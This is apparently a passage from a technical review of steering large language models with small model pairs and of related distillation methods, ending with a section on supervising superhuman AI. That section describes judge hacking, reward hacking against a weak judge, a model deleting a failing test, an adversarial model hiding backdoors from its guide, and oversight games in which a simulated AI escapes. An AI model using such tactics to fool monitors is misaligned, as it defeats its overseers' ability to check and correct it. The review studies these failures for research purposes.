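If a guide is much less capable than the model it steers, its help might fade or turn into harm. The best way to find out is to keep the large model fixed and change the size of the guide. Three of the experiments described earlier did this:

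| Large model and test | Unguided | Smaller guide | Larger guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (774M): prompts that led to toxic text, lower is better | 52% | 12% (124M) | 13% (774M) |
| Qwen2.5-32B: AIME 2024 with ThinkLogit | 14.6% | 22.5% (1.5B) | 35.8% (7B) |
| Qwen2.5-32B: gap closed by RAST on six mathematics tests | 0% | 63% (7B) | 85% (14B) |

Smaller guides still helped in mathematics, but less than larger ones did. The guide's size made almost no difference for toxicity, presumably because even a very small model can learn which words are offensive. The ThinkLogit row probably exaggerates the effect of size, because the steered model may simply have followed its larger guide.

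Yang and colleagues did the reverse and used one guide for two large models. With the same 1.7-billion-parameter pair, the average score on three mathematics contests rose from 13.6% to 33.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 25.9% to 41.1% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The larger model gained fewer points, but it had fewer mistakes to fix. As a share of the problems each model had been getting wrong, the gains were nearly equal, at 22% and 21%. The guide therefore helped almost as much when it was an eighth of the large model's size as when it was about half.

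When the size gap between the models is wider, the results depend on the task. In the CoSteer experiments, a 0.6-billion-parameter model had almost no effect on how well a 32-billion-parameter model followed stated preferences. But the smallest GPT-2 improved the summaries written by Llama-3-8B, which is 65 times its size.

In the clearest case of harm, the guide that lowered Qwen3-14B's average score was more than half that model's size, so the gap in size was not wide. The outcome seems to depend on whether the small model's tuning supplies something the large model lacks or only corrects the small model's own mistakes.

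The risk also depends on how the small models intervene. If the score from a pair of small models is unrelated to quality on some task, a search that uses it to pick among the large model's continuations is choosing at random, so the average answer is about as good as before. Adding the same score to the logits changes the probability of every token and will usually make the text worse. A corrector can do even more damage because it can overwrite a right answer. Selection can also do harm, as when chunk-level beam search made Llama-2-7B-chat's summaries score much lower, which random choice would not have done.

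Comparing the steered model with both the unguided large model and the guide alone would reveal most of these failures. Many published experiments leave out one of these comparisons.

| Failure | Sign | Remedy | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimization | The score keeps rising while a separate measure of quality falls | Choose the search width and strength on a sample of known quality; penalize unusual answers | Strong for reward models, from theory and several experiments; suggestive for small pairs |
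| Ratios of tiny probabilities | Stray tokens appear, and the steered model does worse than its guide | Support-aware gate | One study of one model family, with the clearest benefit in programming |
| Unfamiliar text | Results depend heavily on when guidance starts, or worsen on new subjects | Train the guide on the large model's output | Good for fixed answer options; weak for long answers |
| Capability gap | The steered model barely beats the unguided one, or does worse | Use a larger guide, or one tuned on the large model's mistakes | Moderate that help fades in mathematics; little evidence that size alone causes harm |

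## Steering at decoding time compared with training the large model

Anyone who has a large model's weights can use small models to train it instead of steering it. In its 2023 study of weak-to-strong generalization, OpenAI trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. Since July 2026, several teams have instead trained large models on the difference between two small models' log-probabilities, the same signal that steering adds during generation. Their experiments allow a comparison between training on this signal and steering with it.

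### How the approaches differ

| | Training on weak labels | Steering with a small pair |
|---|---|---|
| What the weak model supplies | Its answers, including its mistakes | The change that tuning made to its scores |
| The large model's weights | Change | Stay fixed |
| Disagreement with the weak model | The large model can learn to depart from it | The large model's scores can outweigh the pair's, but it never learns from the pair's mistakes |
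| Undoing the effect | Reload the old weights | Set λ to zero |
| Main cost | One training run, paid in advance by whoever holds the weights | Extra computation for every token, paid by whoever runs the model |

The 2023 study found that strong pretrained models trained on weak labels consistently beat the models that supplied the labels. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how this can happen using a simplified model, in which the truth is one direction in space and the student's weights are another. They prove that if the student starts close enough to the truth, an average training step makes progress towards it of at least

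μ × distance² − φ × distance

Here μ depends on the task, and φ is a limit on the bias from the weak labels. The expression is positive until the distance falls to φ/μ, after which the labels' bias can cancel further progress. With μ = 0.5 and φ = 0.1, training should bring the student to within about 0.2 of the truth, which is closer than a supervisor 0.4 away.

In this model, a student that starts from random weights learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of checkpoints from the public Pythia and OLMo model families, and found that students began to beat their supervisors only after enough pretraining.

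A frozen model never goes through this process, so a mistake such as the small pair's push towards Lyon recurs every time someone asks.

### Using the small pair's difference as a reward

On-policy distillation trains a student model on text that the student generates. A teacher model assigns probabilities to each possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This works well when the teacher is better than the student, but a weak teacher can make a strong student worse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter student fell from 56.7% to about 50% on AIME 2024 after distillation from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 51.3%.

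Their method, Direct-OPD, rewards the student for the change that reinforcement learning made to the small teacher. It maximises

average of log [π_small-tuned(y | x) / π_small-untuned(y | x)] − α × KL(π ‖ π_start)

where π is the student during training, π_start is the student before training, and the average is over the student's own answers. The optimum is the steered distribution with λ = 1/α. In theory, then, Direct-OPD trains a model to write what steering would already have made it write.

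In practice, the method simplifies the calculation by crediting each token only with its own difference, ignoring its effect on later tokens, and by considering only the tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability. It also adjusts α between 0.5 and 2.5 during training, which corresponds to a steering strength between 0.4 and 2.

The main small pair is R1-Distill-1.5B, the guide in the ThinkLogit experiments, before and after reinforcement learning. These are the students' scores before and after Direct-OPD:

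| Student | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |

R1-Distill-7B and Qwen3-4B were already better than the small tuned model, which scores 51.3% and 37.5% on these tests. They still improved, so they learned something from the difference that they could not have learned from the small model's answers.

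Direct-OPD took about four hours on eight A100 graphics cards, or 32 GPU-hours, but the small model has to be tuned first. In a comparison by Feng and colleagues, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 5,120 GPU-hours for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 10,240 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Training the small model and transferring the result therefore took about half as many GPU-hours as training the larger model directly, and gave better accuracy for the same number of reinforcement learning steps. The saving is far greater when a suitable pair of small models already exists.

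The experiments also show that moving a student too far in the small pair's direction can lower its accuracy. Training on the first 2,000 tokens of each answer gave an average AIME score of 48.8%, while training on the first 6,000 moved the student further in that direction but gave 45.6%. Feng and colleagues suggest that the pair's scores become unreliable late in an answer, where the text is less like what the pair would write. They also found that a higher reward from the pair sometimes accompanied lower accuracy. This is more direct evidence of over-optimizing a small pair's score than the steering experiments provide.

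### Ignoring unreliable parts of the signal

Ratios between tiny probabilities can distort training as well as steering. Direct-OPD gives a token the same reward when its probability rises from two in a million to four in a million as when it rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling*, use Jensen–Shannon divergence, which accounts for the size of the probabilities, to measure how much tuning changed the small model's predictions at each position. They train only on the 10% of positions in each answer where the divergence is largest. Across two pairs of small models and four students, this beat ordinary Direct-OPD in seven of eight cases and tied in the other. The average gain was 0.95 points (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.54).

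Training only on positions with the lowest divergence made the student worse and eventually caused it to collapse. This agrees with the word-by-word measurements, in which a small share of tokens accounted for most of the benefit of reinforcement learning.

In the same experiments, Direct-OPD helped less when the student was stronger at the start. With the small pair that Feng and colleagues mainly used, students that began at 31.3%, 35.6%, 52.0% and 55.4% on the held-out tests gained 5.1, 4.9, 1.5 and 1.1 points, respectively.

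Waypoint-OPD uses a checkpoint from the middle of the small model's training to decide which changes to trust. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Waypoint-OPD*, reason that a change is more trustworthy if the early and late parts of training pushed in the same direction. At each position they multiply the difference by

max(0, cosine of the angle between the early change and the late change)

The changes are lists of numbers, one for each of the student's 16 most probable tokens, after subtracting their weighted average. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens. If both halves of training raised the first token's log-odds by 1, the cosine is 1 and the method keeps the whole difference. If the first half raised them by 4 and the second lowered them by 2, the total change is the same, but the cosine is −1 and the method discards it. (A further adjustment keeps the average strength of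 the signal steady.)

Their small pair was Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning. The tuned version averaged 56.1% on seven mathematics tests.

| Student | Before training | Ordinary distillation | Direct-OPD | Waypoint-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 | 51.0 | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.3 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.0 | 51.2 | 56.0 | 57.9 |

Waypoint-OPD also improved on Direct-OPD by 1.2 to 2.7 points on programming. Hou and colleagues chose each student's checkpoint by its score on AIME 2024, one of the seven mathematics tests, so the averages may be slightly high. More importantly, the best student beat its 4-billion-parameter teacher by only three points.

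The low starting scores also make the gains look larger than they are. Qwen3-8B started at 29.2% on AIME 2024 here but at 77.3% in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. Qwen3 models can answer directly or reason at length first, and the two teams probably used different modes. If so, much of the gain in the table could come from teaching the model to reason at length, which it already does in its other mode.

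### Training towards the steered distribution

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (W2S-OPD; Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses steering to train the large model. A frozen copy of the large model and a pair of small models form the teacher, with their scores added as in proxy-tuning. The student starts as another copy of the large model, writes its own answers, and learns to match the teacher's steered probabilities at each token.

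The team tried three sources for the difference: Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning; two ordinary models of different sizes, as in contrastive decoding; and a single small model given either a correct or a wrong hint about the question. The student was Qwen3-8B, answering directly.

| | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| Small tuned model alone (4B) | 48.8 | 61.5 |
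| Ordinary distillation from the small tuned model | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| W2S-OPD, before and after reinforcement learning | 51.8 | 60.9 |
| W2S-OPD, 4B model minus 0.6B model | 23.0 | 58.8 |
| W2S-OPD, correct hint minus wrong hint | 18.4 | 58.7 |

The student outperformed its small teacher in mathematics but not in programming. The contrast between model sizes improved the student without new tuning, even though both small models were worse than the student. The hints produced small gains and required correct solutions to the training questions.

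Training on mathematics also raised the student's score on graduate-level science questions from 38.9% to 56.5%, above the small teacher's 51.8%. Ordinary distillation reached 54.4%, so most of the gain didn't depend on subtracting the small untuned model. As with λ in steering, a moderate multiplier for the difference worked best, because a small one taught the student little and a large one set a target too far from the student's usual output.

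### Letting the small pair write the training answers

A small pair can also write training data without any help from the large model. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) generates each answer with the score

log-probability under the small tuned model − (1 − a) × log-probability under the small untuned model

where a lies between 0 and 1, and values from 0.3 to 0.5 generally worked best. A filter removes tokens that the small tuned model considers unlikely. The large model first learns to imitate these answers, and then goes through DPO, which treats them as better than its own.

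The table gives averages over four scores from two tests of open-ended instructions. The small models have 3 billion parameters.

| Training of the large model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Imitating the small untuned model's answers | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| Imitation with a confidence term | 25.3 | 16.0 |
| Imitating the small tuned model's answers | 35.9 | 27.2 |
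| Imitating the contrastive answers | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| The same, followed by DPO | 52.7 | 41.6 |

The confidence term comes from the 2023 OpenAI study and encourages the large model to keep its own predictions when they conflict with the weak labels. Even with this term, imitating the small Qwen model's ordinary answers left the 7-billion-parameter model slightly worse than its supervisor, which averages 37.8 after DPO tuning. Training on contrastive answers from the same pair of small models raised the large model's score well above the supervisor's.

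Gains were smaller when the size gap between the two models was wider. A 7-billion-parameter model improved more with a 7-billion-parameter weak model than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The paper attributes this to the gap, but a larger weak model also writes better answers, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Steering as a trial run for training

If the steered distribution is the training target, a developer could steer first to find out whether training is worthwhile. Yang and colleagues tested this with the same 4-billion-parameter model and small pairs as in their gate test. They saved each of the three small tuned models at four points during its reinforcement learning. For each of the 12 checkpoints, they steered the frozen large model and separately trained a student with Direct-OPD.

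The steered frozen model and the trained students scored similarly throughout mathematics and instruction following, and at the last three programming checkpoints. At the earliest programming checkpoint, steering did much worse than training, so a developer who relied on steering to judge that checkpoint would have underrated it. Steering needs only a fraction of the computation that training does because it doesn't update any weights. All 12 comparisons used the same large model and small pairs of the same size, so the agreement may be weaker with other models or sizes.

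A theorem in the same paper gives a condition under which training can reproduce the steered distribution exactly. A language model's last layer computes logits from a list of numbers called features, which summarise the text so far. Suppose that training changes only this last layer. Let A be a table of the large model's features, with one row for each text, and let D be a table of the small pair's score differences for the same texts, after subtracting each row's average. The student can match steering exactly if and only if

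D = AM

for some table of numbers M. In words, the large model's features must contain enough information to compute the small pair's differences by weighted sums. Adding λM to the last layer's weights then gives the steered distribution, and ordinary training converges to it.

For example, suppose tuning made the small model more likely to write "check" after an equation. The student can learn this change exactly if one of the large model's features indicates whether the text has just reached an equation, but can only approximate it if no combination of those features carries that information.

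The condition applies to the difference between the two small models. Anything they have in common cancels out, so the student doesn't need to be able to represent either model in full. When the features cover only part of the difference, the remaining error has an upper bound that grows with the square of λ and the square of the uncovered part.

The theorem gives a condition under which steering a frozen model could predict the result of training it, but it doesn't show that steering usually will. Real training changes the features as well as the last layer, and a larger model may lack a feature that a smaller one has. The paper doesn't measure whether the condition holds in the models it tests.

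### Training on steered answers that pass a check

The same team's training method, inference-time-guided rejection fine-tuning (IT-RFT), teaches the large model from its own steered answers. The frozen large model first writes one answer to each training question while the small pair steers it, with the gate against extreme probability ratios in place. The software discards answers that fail an automatic check, break the required format or degenerate into nonsense. The large model then learns to imitate the rest, and afterwards runs without the small pair.

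| Test | Direct-OPD | Waypoint-OPD | IT-RFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19.8 | 19.6 | 24.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 17.1 | 19.2 | 19.6 |
| AMC 2023 | 56.4 | 60.2 | 64.5 |
| MATH500 | 80.5 | 79.8 | 82.0 |
| Minerva | 30.1 | 30.1 | 28.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.6 | 44.8 | 46.3 |
| Average | 41.4 | 42.3 | 44.2 |

The comparison isn't quite equal, because IT-RFT uses correct answers to choose its training data and the other two methods don't. The frozen steered model averaged 33.0% on the two AIME tests and AMC, compared with 31.1% for the Direct-OPD student and 36.1% for the IT-RFT student. Direct-OPD made the model faster to run than steering did, but not more accurate. Most of IT-RFT's lead over steering probably comes from discarding wrong answers.

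But the check alone isn't enough. The next table shows the 4-billion-parameter student's average scores on the same three tests after learning from correct answers by different writers.

| Writer of the training answers | Writer's own score | Correct answers kept | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student itself, unsteered | 13.6 | 209 | 20.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.3 | 2,961 | 25.9 |
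| Qwen3-8B | 38.9 | 3,136 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.3 | 3,467 | 33.1 |
| The student itself, steered | 33.0 | 2,623 | 36.1 |

The student improved more when trained on steered answers than on answers from Qwen3-14B, although Qwen3-14B is better at mathematics and supplied more correct solutions. This is probably because steered answers are closer to what the student would generate itself, which makes them easier to learn from. Steering also produced more than 12 times as many correct answers as the student did alone.

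The method also worked on a 14-billion-parameter student with the same small pair. Training the student on checked steered answers gave 41.6%, compared with 32.6% for training on its own checked answers. The frozen student had already reached 41.1% with steering, so the main benefit of training this larger model was that it no longer needed the small pair.

Training one student for mathematics, programming and instruction following together gave these results:

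| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Instruction following | Average | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT-RFT | 33.9 | 68.3 | 39.1 | 47.1 | 14.8 |
| Δ-MOPD | 31.0 | 69.7 | 35.8 | 45.5 | 100.4 |
| Direct-OPD, with a small pair for each area | 31.8 | 67.6 | 34.8 | 44.7 | 108.4 |

(Δ-MOPD combines the differences from several small tuned models.)

IT-RFT used about a seventh as much compute as the other methods, partly because it generated one answer per question, while Direct-OPD generated four. Where Yang and colleagues specify what they counted, they include generating answers and training the student, but not the reinforcement learning that produced the small tuned models. All three methods need that training, so a team that had to do it first would save a smaller share of the total compute by choosing IT-RFT.

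### What an answer checker adds

Training the large model with automatic checks on its answers brings in information that the small pair doesn't have. The small tuned models in these experiments also learned from such checks during reinforcement learning, but only on answers they wrote themselves. Checks on the large model's answers can reward a solution that the small model could never have found.

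On-policy reverse distillation (OPRD) uses this to let the large model disagree with its weak teacher. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, start with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a checker scores the student's answers. At each token this gives a gradient g, the direction in which training would move the student's scores. Let d be the direction of the small pair's difference, scaled to length 1. OPRD replaces g with

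g + λ(g · d)d

where λ is a training setting of up to 0.5 by default. The product g · d is positive when the checker and the small pair favour the same change, so OPRD speeds that change up. When they favour opposite changes the product is negative, and OPRD speeds up the move away from the small pair. In both cases the checker decides which way the student goes. OPRD strengthens moves away from the pair only gradually, because they are less reliable early in training.

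On logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, one small teacher solved 29% and its 8-billion-parameter student reached about 88%. But OPRD can't help when all the student's attempts at a question get the same score, because the scores then provide no direction, so g is zero and there is nothing to amplify. This happened often with a 1.7-billion-parameter student whose answers to these puzzles were mostly invalid.

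Park and colleagues compared several methods on AIME 2024, the logic puzzles and a text-editing task. The scores are averages over five points during training, so they reflect how quickly each method learns as well as its final result.

| Model or method | Checks the student's answers? | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training (8B) | – | 13.2 |
| Small tuned model (4B) | – | 44.0 |
| Direct-OPD | No | 37.8 |
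| Reinforcement learning alone | Yes | 45.4 |
| W2S-OPD | No | 49.2 |
| OPRD | Yes | 60.8 |

Park and colleagues found that Direct-OPD did worse than reinforcement learning alone, whereas Feng and colleagues had found the opposite. But Feng and colleagues matched steps spent on the small model against steps spent on the large one, while Park and colleagues counted only the student's training. Park and colleagues also used the strength settings from the original papers, which may not have suited these models. Direct-OPD's advantage over reinforcement learning evidently depends on the set-up.

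### Running costs and the choice between them

Steering needs no further training once the pair of small models exists, but it slows every answer. In Yang and colleagues' tests on one graphics card, a 4-billion-parameter model generated 5,600 tokens per second alone and 2,400 when steered by its small pair. Steering added about 238 seconds per million tokens.

At that rate, and assuming similar hardware, the 14.8 GPU-hours used to train with IT-RFT are recovered after about 224 million tokens, or 224,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. Recovering the 108.4 GPU-hours of the Direct-OPD run would take about 1.6 billion tokens. A busy service could generate that much text quickly, but a research group might never do so. The break-even point also depends on model size. The two small models here are together nearly as large as the model they steer, whereas proxy-tuning slowed a 70-billion-parameter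 model by a factor of only about 1.5. Training a larger model also takes more compute.

Steering is the better choice for someone who can see a model's token scores but can't change its weights, or who needs a different adjustment for each user. Training is better for a model that will answer many similar requests, especially if a program can check its answers. A developer who is still choosing between pairs of small models can try several by steering, then train the large model with the best pair.

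When answers can't be checked, the main reason to train the large model instead of steering it at decoding time is speed. Direct-OPD and W2S-OPD train the large model to match the steered distribution, so even perfect training would reproduce the small pair's mistakes along with its useful guidance.

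## Whether these results bear on overseeing AI that surpasses humans

Mistakes in a small model's guidance matter most when nobody can check the result, as would be the case with AI more capable than humans. Zhou and colleagues call their method weak-to-strong generalization, as do Ji and colleagues. An appendix to the Aligner paper also proposes Aligner as an approach to "superalignment", OpenAI's name for the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can no longer follow.

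The shared term covers at least three claims, and evidence for one of them doesn't necessarily support the others.

| Claim | What has to be true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap customization | Small models can change a large model's behaviour for less than it costs to tune it | A company gives a chatbot its own tone |
| Release of existing ability | The large model can already do the task but rarely does so unaided | An untuned model starts to check its steps |
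| Oversight | Guidance still helps on work that is too hard for the small model, and the people who tuned it, to judge reliably | Choosing between two versions of a proof that nobody can follow |

Most experiments on steering test the first two claims. The third is the one that matters for superhuman AI.

### Why a weak guide might be enough

People's preferences about an answer may be much simpler than the knowledge needed to write it. Suppose a user asks a very capable model to make a failing software test pass. The model can repair the bug or delete the test. A small model that has learned programmers' preferences can disfavour deleting the test without finding the bug.

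Suppose the large model gives deletion and repair a probability of 0.5 each. If tuning multiplied the small model's probability of deletion by 0.1 and its probability of repair by 1.2, steering with λ = 1 would cut the large model's chance of deletion to about 8%. The large model still has to make the repair, using knowledge that the small model lacks and that steering does not change.

The guide is also a separate, small model, so a developer can test it thousands of times, retrain it with little compute, and replace it if it turns out to be wrong.

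Another argument is that checking work can be easier than producing it. A computer can instantly check a large number's two prime factors by multiplying them, but finding those factors can be practically impossible. Ji and colleagues argue similarly that a corrector can concentrate on how an answer should fit human values because the large model has worked out how to answer. They contrast this with the 2023 OpenAI study, in which the weak model labelled each question without seeing the strong model's response. Aligner's corrector sees the strong model's response, so it can build on what that model knows.

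These arguments work well for the deleted test, because the small model can recognise the bad option on sight, but oversight also has to catch bad options that look the same as good ones.

### When right and wrong look the same to the small pair

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the example of a superhuman model writing a billion lines of code, but even a single line can be hard to supervise. For example, a large model might rewrite a bank's payment system. The program locks an account while it changes the balance, so that two payments can't interfere. It should record the payment and then release the lock. If it releases the lock first, it still passes the usual tests, and loses money only when two payments arrive at almost the same moment.

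Both versions look like ordinary code to the small models, and tuning taught them nothing about locks. With invented probabilities, the arithmetic is:

| | Correct version | Flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Small model, untuned | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Small model, tuned | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Tuned ÷ untuned | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Steered, λ = 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Steered, λ = 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

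Steering does nothing here. In general,

odds of the correct version after steering = odds before × (R_correct / R_flawed)^λ

where R is the small tuned model's probability for a version divided by the small untuned model's. When the two ratios are equal, the bracket is 1 and no value of λ makes a difference. The same happens if both small models prefer the flawed version two to one, because a shared preference cancels.

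Weak-to-strong search doesn't help either. The two versions get equal scores, so the software breaks the tie at random and selects the flawed version as often as the large model writes it. A corrector that can't tell the versions apart will treat them alike. It may copy both, which leaves the flaw in place, or swap the two lines in both, which repairs one version and breaks the other.

An exact tie would be unusual, but a weak signal helps little. The small pair scores the whole text, including its layout, variable names and comments. Suppose that these features make the scores of different drafts vary independently with a standard deviation of 5, and that handling the lock correctly adds 0.1. When the software compares a correct draft with a flawed one, it picks the correct one 50.6% of the time. If flawed drafts also tend to be tidier, the search will select them more often than correct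 ones.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports a real case in much simpler material. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was learning to write arithmetic solutions that a 7-billion-parameter judge would accept. In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The smaller model derived all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge gave the solution 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1 and accepted it. The judge was nearly five times the size of the other model and only had to check a sum, whereas the flaw in an advanced proof could depend on a theorem that the judge has never learned.

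### Do better models make less visible mistakes?

Cases like the payment system might be rare if a more capable model's remaining errors were as easy to see as a weak model's. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether they are, using 15 models. Each model wrote solutions and judged those of all 15 without seeing the right answers, writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

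On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, which is much better at mathematics. The comparison used the same problems for every solver, so harder questions don't explain the drop. Weak models' solutions often contained contradictions that the judge could detect. Strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

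More capable judges were generally better, but not on the hardest problems. In mathematics, accuracy on these problems levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, which fails when the problem is too hard for them. When a judge rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, its own working contained a mistake 39% of the time.

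These judges could reason at length about a solution, whereas a small pair only supplies probabilities for the text. Subtle errors are therefore likely to be at least as hard for a small pair to detect, although this study tested no small pairs.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the effect of the capability gap itself. They had models of different abilities play four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer. They rated general ability with Elo scores, the system used in chess, in which a lead of 400 points means that the stronger player should win about ten games for every one it loses. From the results they estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points stronger:

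| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find a hidden enemy through group discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The trends are more encouraging for debate, since more capable judges did better and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from extra ability than overseers did, because stronger models more often produced working backdoors, though these were no better hidden.

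These estimates already allow for chains of oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. A chain can help when an overseer has the advantage over an equally capable system. When the overseen system has that advantage, a single step is best, because every step in a chain has to succeed. If each of four steps succeeds 90% of the time, the chain succeeds 66% of the time.

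The games are artificial. The models misbehaved because they were told to, and people could often spot the backdoors easily. So the percentages are poor forecasts of real oversight, but they don't support the idea that weak supervision keeps working as the gap widens.

### Stronger supervisors behind the scenes

The steering experiments largely avoided this problem, because something more capable or more reliable than the small model taught it and graded the result. OpenAI's GPT-4 models did much of the teaching and grading for weak-to-strong search, Aligner and CritICL, which Wu and colleagues also describe as weak-to-strong generalization.

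Zhou and colleagues leave open whether their search can help on tasks with right answers or only tailors a model's existing knowledge and skills to people's preferences. Later work with score differences suggests that pairs of small models can help on such tasks. The best evidence that these results bear on oversight is probably ThinkLogit's gain in science, where the guide was worse than the large model. But the guide had learned to reason from R1, a far stronger model, and no such teacher would be available for tasks that no existing expert can do.

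In a cleaner test, researchers would train the pair of small models only on labels as unreliable as the pair's own judgments, use it to steer a much stronger model on problems the pair can't solve, and look at the true answers only at the end. They would also have to choose the steering strength without those answers or a reliable judge.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's accuracy can fall during training when its judge is unreliable. At Google DeepMind, the researchers trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a smaller, frozen Gemini model as its judge. The judge's scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. The decline started sooner with an even weaker judge. The researchers could see the peak because they had the answers, and they point out that a developer without answers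 wouldn't know when to stop training.

Steering offers some protection against this failure. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the large model's weights changed in response to the judge's scores, so it could learn what fooled the judge. A steered model's weights stay fixed, so it can't learn this way. But a wide search can still find answers that fool the guide, and training the large model on the small pair's signal removes the protection.

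Wang questions whether the capability gap between the judge and the model it oversees is what matters. The study trained models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against eight judges, in 12 combinations. A 3-billion-parameter judge, for example, went from accepting 57% of the smaller model's answers to accepting 91%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The extent of deception depended mainly on how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start (rank correlation −0.69). In two planned comparisons, the judge with the larger lead over the model in training was fooled sooner, the opposite of what one would expect if the capability gap determined how quickly a judge is fooled.

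Eleven of the 12 combinations used a judge at least as large as the model it judged. The one smaller judge solved the problems about as well as the model did. The study therefore provides little evidence about judges much less capable than the model they judge. If a judge's success depends on its own skill at the task, there is no reason to expect weak judges to do well on superhuman work, where their skill would be lowest.

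### A large model that works against its guide

Steering mostly reweights or selects from the continuations that the large model proposes. The large models in these experiments were ordinary chatbots and untuned models, and guidance helped because good continuations were already among their likely ones. A model trying to get a backdoor past its guide could make sure that good continuations were unlikely.

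If the large model writes 16 versions of a program and puts a backdoor in all of them, the search returns the highest-scoring version, which has a backdoor even if the scoring favors honest code.

Adding score differences can in principle do more, because it can raise the probability of a line that the large model would almost never write. Suppose the large model gives the honest line a probability of one in a million, and tuning multiplies that line's odds against the backdoor by 100. With λ = 1, the steered probability is about one in 10,000. Setting λ to 3 would raise it to about a half, but also cube every other ratio in the program, including the meaningless ones between tiny probabilities.

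A corrector is the exception because it can replace the backdoor. But it has to recognise the backdoor first, so the problem of the payment system applies here too. A capable adversary would choose flaws that the corrector can't detect.

This objection is much weaker for a cooperative model. If the large model usually writes the correct payment code and the small pair only makes it more polite, nothing goes wrong. But then the code is safe because of the large model, and the small pair isn't overseeing it in any useful sense. The approach in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also relies on trusting the strong model. It avoids harm from bad weak labels by training the strong model on its own predictions wherever it seems to know the answer.

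### Giving a weak judge more information

A small pair can't choose between the two payment programs because it lacks information that a stronger model could supply. In debate, a 2018 method for supervising strong AI, capable models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. A critic might point to the line that releases the lock too early, and the judge would then need to check that line instead of the whole program.

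Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a version of debate in which one strong model answers and another criticizes. On programming and logic puzzles, the critic helped the weaker judge in three of five pairs of models, raising its score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that counts right and wrong answers equally, mainly because the judge endorsed fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked less of the work once it had the critic's opinion. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

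In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, debate also kept accuracy near its peak for much longer. That matters more than the rise in peak accuracy, from 72.6% without a critic to 74.7% with one. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. But the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, because in early runs the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length.

People may be better judges of debates than small models are. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known scientific developments. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while talking to a single adviser didn't help. Even so, 58% is modest for a choice between two statements. Results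 varied among AI judges. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, a fall that could be chance.

This complicates the analogy behind weak-to-strong research, in which a small model stands in for human supervisors. If people and small models respond differently to the same evidence, a small model's success or failure doesn't prove that people would get the same result.

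Debate also depends on at least one model pointing out the flaw in an answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assumes that when two stronger models agree, the judge will almost always accept their answer. Under that assumption, the judge will almost always accept a flawed answer if both models miss the flaw or choose not to mention it.

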